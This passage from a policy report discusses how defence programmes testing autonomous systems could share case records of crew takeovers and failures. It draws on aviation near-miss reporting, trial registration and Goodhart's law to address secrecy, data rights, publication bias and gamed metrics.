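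The calculation assumes that the programmes are alike, meaning that nobody had reason beforehand to expect the new one to do better or worse than the others. The older results support this assumption only weakly. If all three programmes had the same true failure rate, chance would make their results differ at least this much about one time in seven, so they may or may not be alike. A board can also test the method on results it already knows. The method would have predicted one or two failures for the second programme from the results of the first and third, but the second had six.

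If the assumption is false, the estimate can be too low or too high. Suppose the new machine gives crews less warning and its true failure rate is 12%. It would still have about an 8% chance of passing 20 tests in a row. The board would then expect about 50 failures in 1,000 real takeovers, but there would be about 120. If the true rate were 1%, the borrowed figure would be five times too high. More testing gradually corrects the error. After another 100 tests with 12 failures, the estimate for the 12% machine would rise to 9.4%.

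Detailed records help a board decide which programmes to pool. Suppose they show that the second programme, with its six failures, had a slow radio link, while the first and third had fast ones. The board would then estimate a new programme's failure rate at 2.5% if it had a fast link, using only the first and third programmes, or at 10% if it had a slow link, using the second. The board should be wary of this explanation, because someone who compares programmes across 12 fields will nearly always find a difference. A few tests with the link deliberately slowed would show whether the delay caused the failures.

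### What programmes share now

The Pentagon has been collecting lessons about testing autonomy for more than a decade. According to the Department of War's *Autonomous Systems*, its developmental testers sponsored a workshop on the challenges in 2015, and workshops on lessons and best practices in 2019 and 2022. They also sponsor a continuing effort to gather lessons from the armed services, NASA, the standards agency NIST, industry and universities. Its staff work directly with some programmes, which probably spreads lessons better than a document does.

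Case studies have come more slowly. The Department of Defense planned to publish its guidebook on testing autonomous systems in 2024 but released it in September 2025. The department promises examples and case studies for land, sea, air, space and swarms (groups of machines that coordinate with one another) in a later addendum. Without them, a tester can read how the guidebook's dozens of test methods should work but can't see where they failed.

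In January 2021, the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) held another workshop, on operational testing, for people from industry and universities. They thought that developers' greatest failing was to neglect the human part of the system. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?* presents the workshop's recommendations. One is to measure what matters to the mission rather than what is easy to measure, such as an algorithm's speed. Another is to match the context of a test to the context of use, for instance by recording data inside software that units already use, which does not disturb the operator. Such recordings could fill in the reliance field of a case record automatically. But the recommendations came from discussion and are more opinions about what would work than results from programmes that tried it.

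The European Defence Agency has come closer to a common format. Another annex to its white paper covers nine military uses of AI, from aerial refuelling to the failure of a decision aid, under the same headings: a description, the expected effects and the people involved. The fixed headings make it easy to see, for example, that refuelling and air defence both change an operator's workload. But the entries describe what a kind of system might do, so they cannot show how well any particular system performed.

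NATO has worked more on principles and certification. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began developing a certification standard for responsible AI in February 2023. The alliance also has a lessons-learned centre in Lisbon, and in February 2025 it opened a joint centre with Ukraine in Bydgoszcz, Poland, to study lessons from the war in Ukraine. Allies therefore have places to exchange cases, but there appears to be no public collection, from NATO or anyone else, that records both operators' trust and the measured reliability of the systems they used.

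### Confidential reporting in civil aviation

Civil aviation has shared reports of near misses for half a century. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

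The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of what happened.
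2. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may phone the reporter for details.
3. They remove the names and return the identifying part of the form to the reporter.
4. They alert the FAA or others who can fix an urgent hazard, and put anonymous reports in a public database.

In return, the FAA does not fine people or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days and have a clean record for the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

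The system has received roughly two million reports, which is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes if they feel safe doing so. Its effect on accidents is much harder to establish. Flying on US airlines has become far safer since 1976, but airlines also introduced ground-proximity alarms, better simulators and training in how crews work together. Nobody compared airlines that had confidential reporting with airlines that did not. The reports cannot provide accident or error rates either, because people choose what to report, so a rise in reports may mean more danger or more willingness to report.

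Collecting near misses also achieves little if nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records showing that helicopters and airliners had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport more than 15,000 times in just over three years. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The helicopter route had stayed open even though the danger was evident in these records.

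A military version would face further difficulties. A gunner who accepts a wrong target box may never learn of it, whereas a pilot who has descended too low usually finds out. Thousands of crews fly the same type of airliner for decades, so one crew's report is useful to many others for years, but a robot's software may change within a month and make a report out of date. An enemy could also use a military database to find weaknesses in the systems, a risk that airlines do not face.

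### Secrecy and data rights

Some entries in a case record are justifiably secret. "The robot's boxes are unreliable in smoke" would be a useful warning to another programme, but it would be equally useful to an enemy with smoke grenades. But people can also keep much more secret out of habit. Every page of the ARLIS workshop report is marked "not for public release", although the report is unclassified, contains general advice and is now on the laboratory's website.

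Programmes could write each record in two layers. A general layer would describe the pattern ("crews did not notice when the sensor degraded"), and a restricted layer would hold the ranges, rates and conditions. Data-centric security, which the European Defence Agency describes and NATO is adopting, could help allies share these layers. Labels attached to each piece of encrypted data control who may open it, so a partner could read one field of a record without seeing the next. The agency warns that finding and labelling old data is expensive and prone to error, so the technique is better suited to new records.

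A vendor may own the information that another programme needs. Standard US defence contracts have long given the government unlimited rights in test data if the contract specified the test as part of the work. If a company ran the test at its own expense, the government may get no data, or may have to keep the data to itself. The government can prevent this by listing the tests and the case record in the contract before signing it, when it has the most bargaining power. Many prototype projects use more flexible agreements in which the two sides negotiate data rights each time, so an official in a hurry can easily sign those rights away.

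Vendors reasonably object that a rival could use detailed failure data to win the next competition. An independent keeper could hold the full records and give other programmes only the patterns and pooled counts. That would protect trade secrets, but the keeper would need funding for staff who understand both weapons and statistics.

### Blame and missing failures

Crews and certifiers will not report mistakes that could end their careers. The armed services already partly address this problem for aircraft accidents. The US Air Force, for example, can hold separate safety and legal investigations. The safety investigation may promise witnesses confidentiality and uses their statements only to prevent further accidents, while the legal investigation establishes the facts for courts and families. A case record could draw on the safety investigation.

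The protection must have limits, because armies have to investigate a strike that may have been unlawful, and a confidential report should not shield the person who ordered it. Near misses are easier to start with, because nobody has died and the crew usually know things the logs don't record, such as why they hesitated.

Programmes also tend to publish successes. In the pooling example, if the programme with six failures had not shared its results, the other two would have had three failures in 80 tests. The new programme would then have estimated its own rate at 2.5% instead of 5%, even though every number in the records was correct.

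A good remedy from medicine is to register a trial and its main measure before the trial begins. In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US health institute. Of the trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 later trials. Other changes may have contributed, but a fall that large suggests that earlier researchers often chose which result to emphasise after seeing the data. A defence programme could register its takeover tests too, in a classified register if necessary, so that other programmes would at least know when a result was missing.

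### Different measures and gamed targets

Two programmes can define the same measure differently. Suppose each runs 40 takeover tests in which crews notice the system failure 30 times and respond too late in three of those cases. One programme counts only the failures that crews noticed and reports that 3 of 30 takeovers failed, or 10%. The other also counts the ten unnoticed failures and reports 13 of 40, or 32.5%, so an average of the two rates would fit neither definition.

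The European Defence Agency argues that shared standards are essential if people are to apply measures in the same way, to both human teams and machines. In an older report, the Pentagon's centre for test statistics recommends standardised, repeatable and traceable measures, but concedes that none have historically existed for abilities such as perceiving, reasoning and deciding (STAT COE, 2021). The Army laboratory where Mezzacappa and colleagues worked had to develop standards for measuring trust in AI-enabled weapons.

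Programmes could agree on a few definitions now, such as when a takeover counts as failed, and always report raw counts, even without perfect scales. The Pentagon's handling of simulations is a precedent. According to the Department of Defense, a military standard provides templates for documenting how engineers checked a simulation, so that other teams can reuse it, and officials must still accredit the simulation for each intended use. Case records should also follow a common form, and programmes should judge whether a case applies each time they use one.

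Once programmes share a measure, officials will want to rank programmes by it, which can make it less reliable (Goodhart's law). Suppose funding depends on the share of failed takeovers. A programme could lower that share by staging more obvious faults, telling crews which week to expect them or choosing its best crews. The figures would improve even though ordinary crews were no better at stopping the robot. Near-miss counts are even easier to manipulate, because a unit whose commander criticises it for having too many can stop reporting them.

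The Department of Defense points out that a numerical limit, such as one on computing power, encourages developers to aim at it or design around it. The department prefers rules tied to a decision. Directive 3000.09, for instance, requires senior review when a weapon can select and engage targets by itself, and it needed only small changes after a decade of rapid progress in AI. The rule has lasted, but a developer could still avoid the review by adding an approval button that crews have no time to use properly.

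Several precautions would make gaming harder. Independent testers can choose the faults and change them between trials. Programmes can report measures in pairs, such as missed failures and needless takeovers, so that nobody can improve one by worsening the other unnoticed. Auditors can compare a sample of records with the raw logs. Most importantly, officials can keep the case records out of funding decisions and hold separate trials for approval. They will find this separation hard to maintain because the records would be the most convenient evidence they had.

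### When a practice deserves to be called "best"

Defence guidance often uses "best practice" for methods that experts consider sensible. But "best" implies a comparison, so someone should have tested the method against an alternative and measured the result. For example, a new alert should be called best practice only if crews who use it stop more failures than crews who use the old one, without a matching rise in needless takeovers. Approval from every crew that saw mock-ups in a workshop would not show this.

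The practice should also have worked in several programmes, including some that its inventors did not run, and the record should include programmes that tried it and gave up. Its users should be able to say where it stops working. For example, asking for a pilot's consent stops working when there are only seconds to act. A practice that has passed none of these tests can still be worth using, but it should be called something more modest, such as "promising".

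Sharing case studies should have to meet the same standard. The Pentagon could give two panels of certifiers the same assurance cases, let only one panel consult the case records, and ask both for the probability that each claim will hold in service. After a year or two, it could compare their forecasts with how the claims held up. If the panel with the records did better, the library would be worth its cost. If it did worse, perhaps because its members had applied failure rates from programmes unlike their own, the Pentagon should share the failure patterns without the rates.
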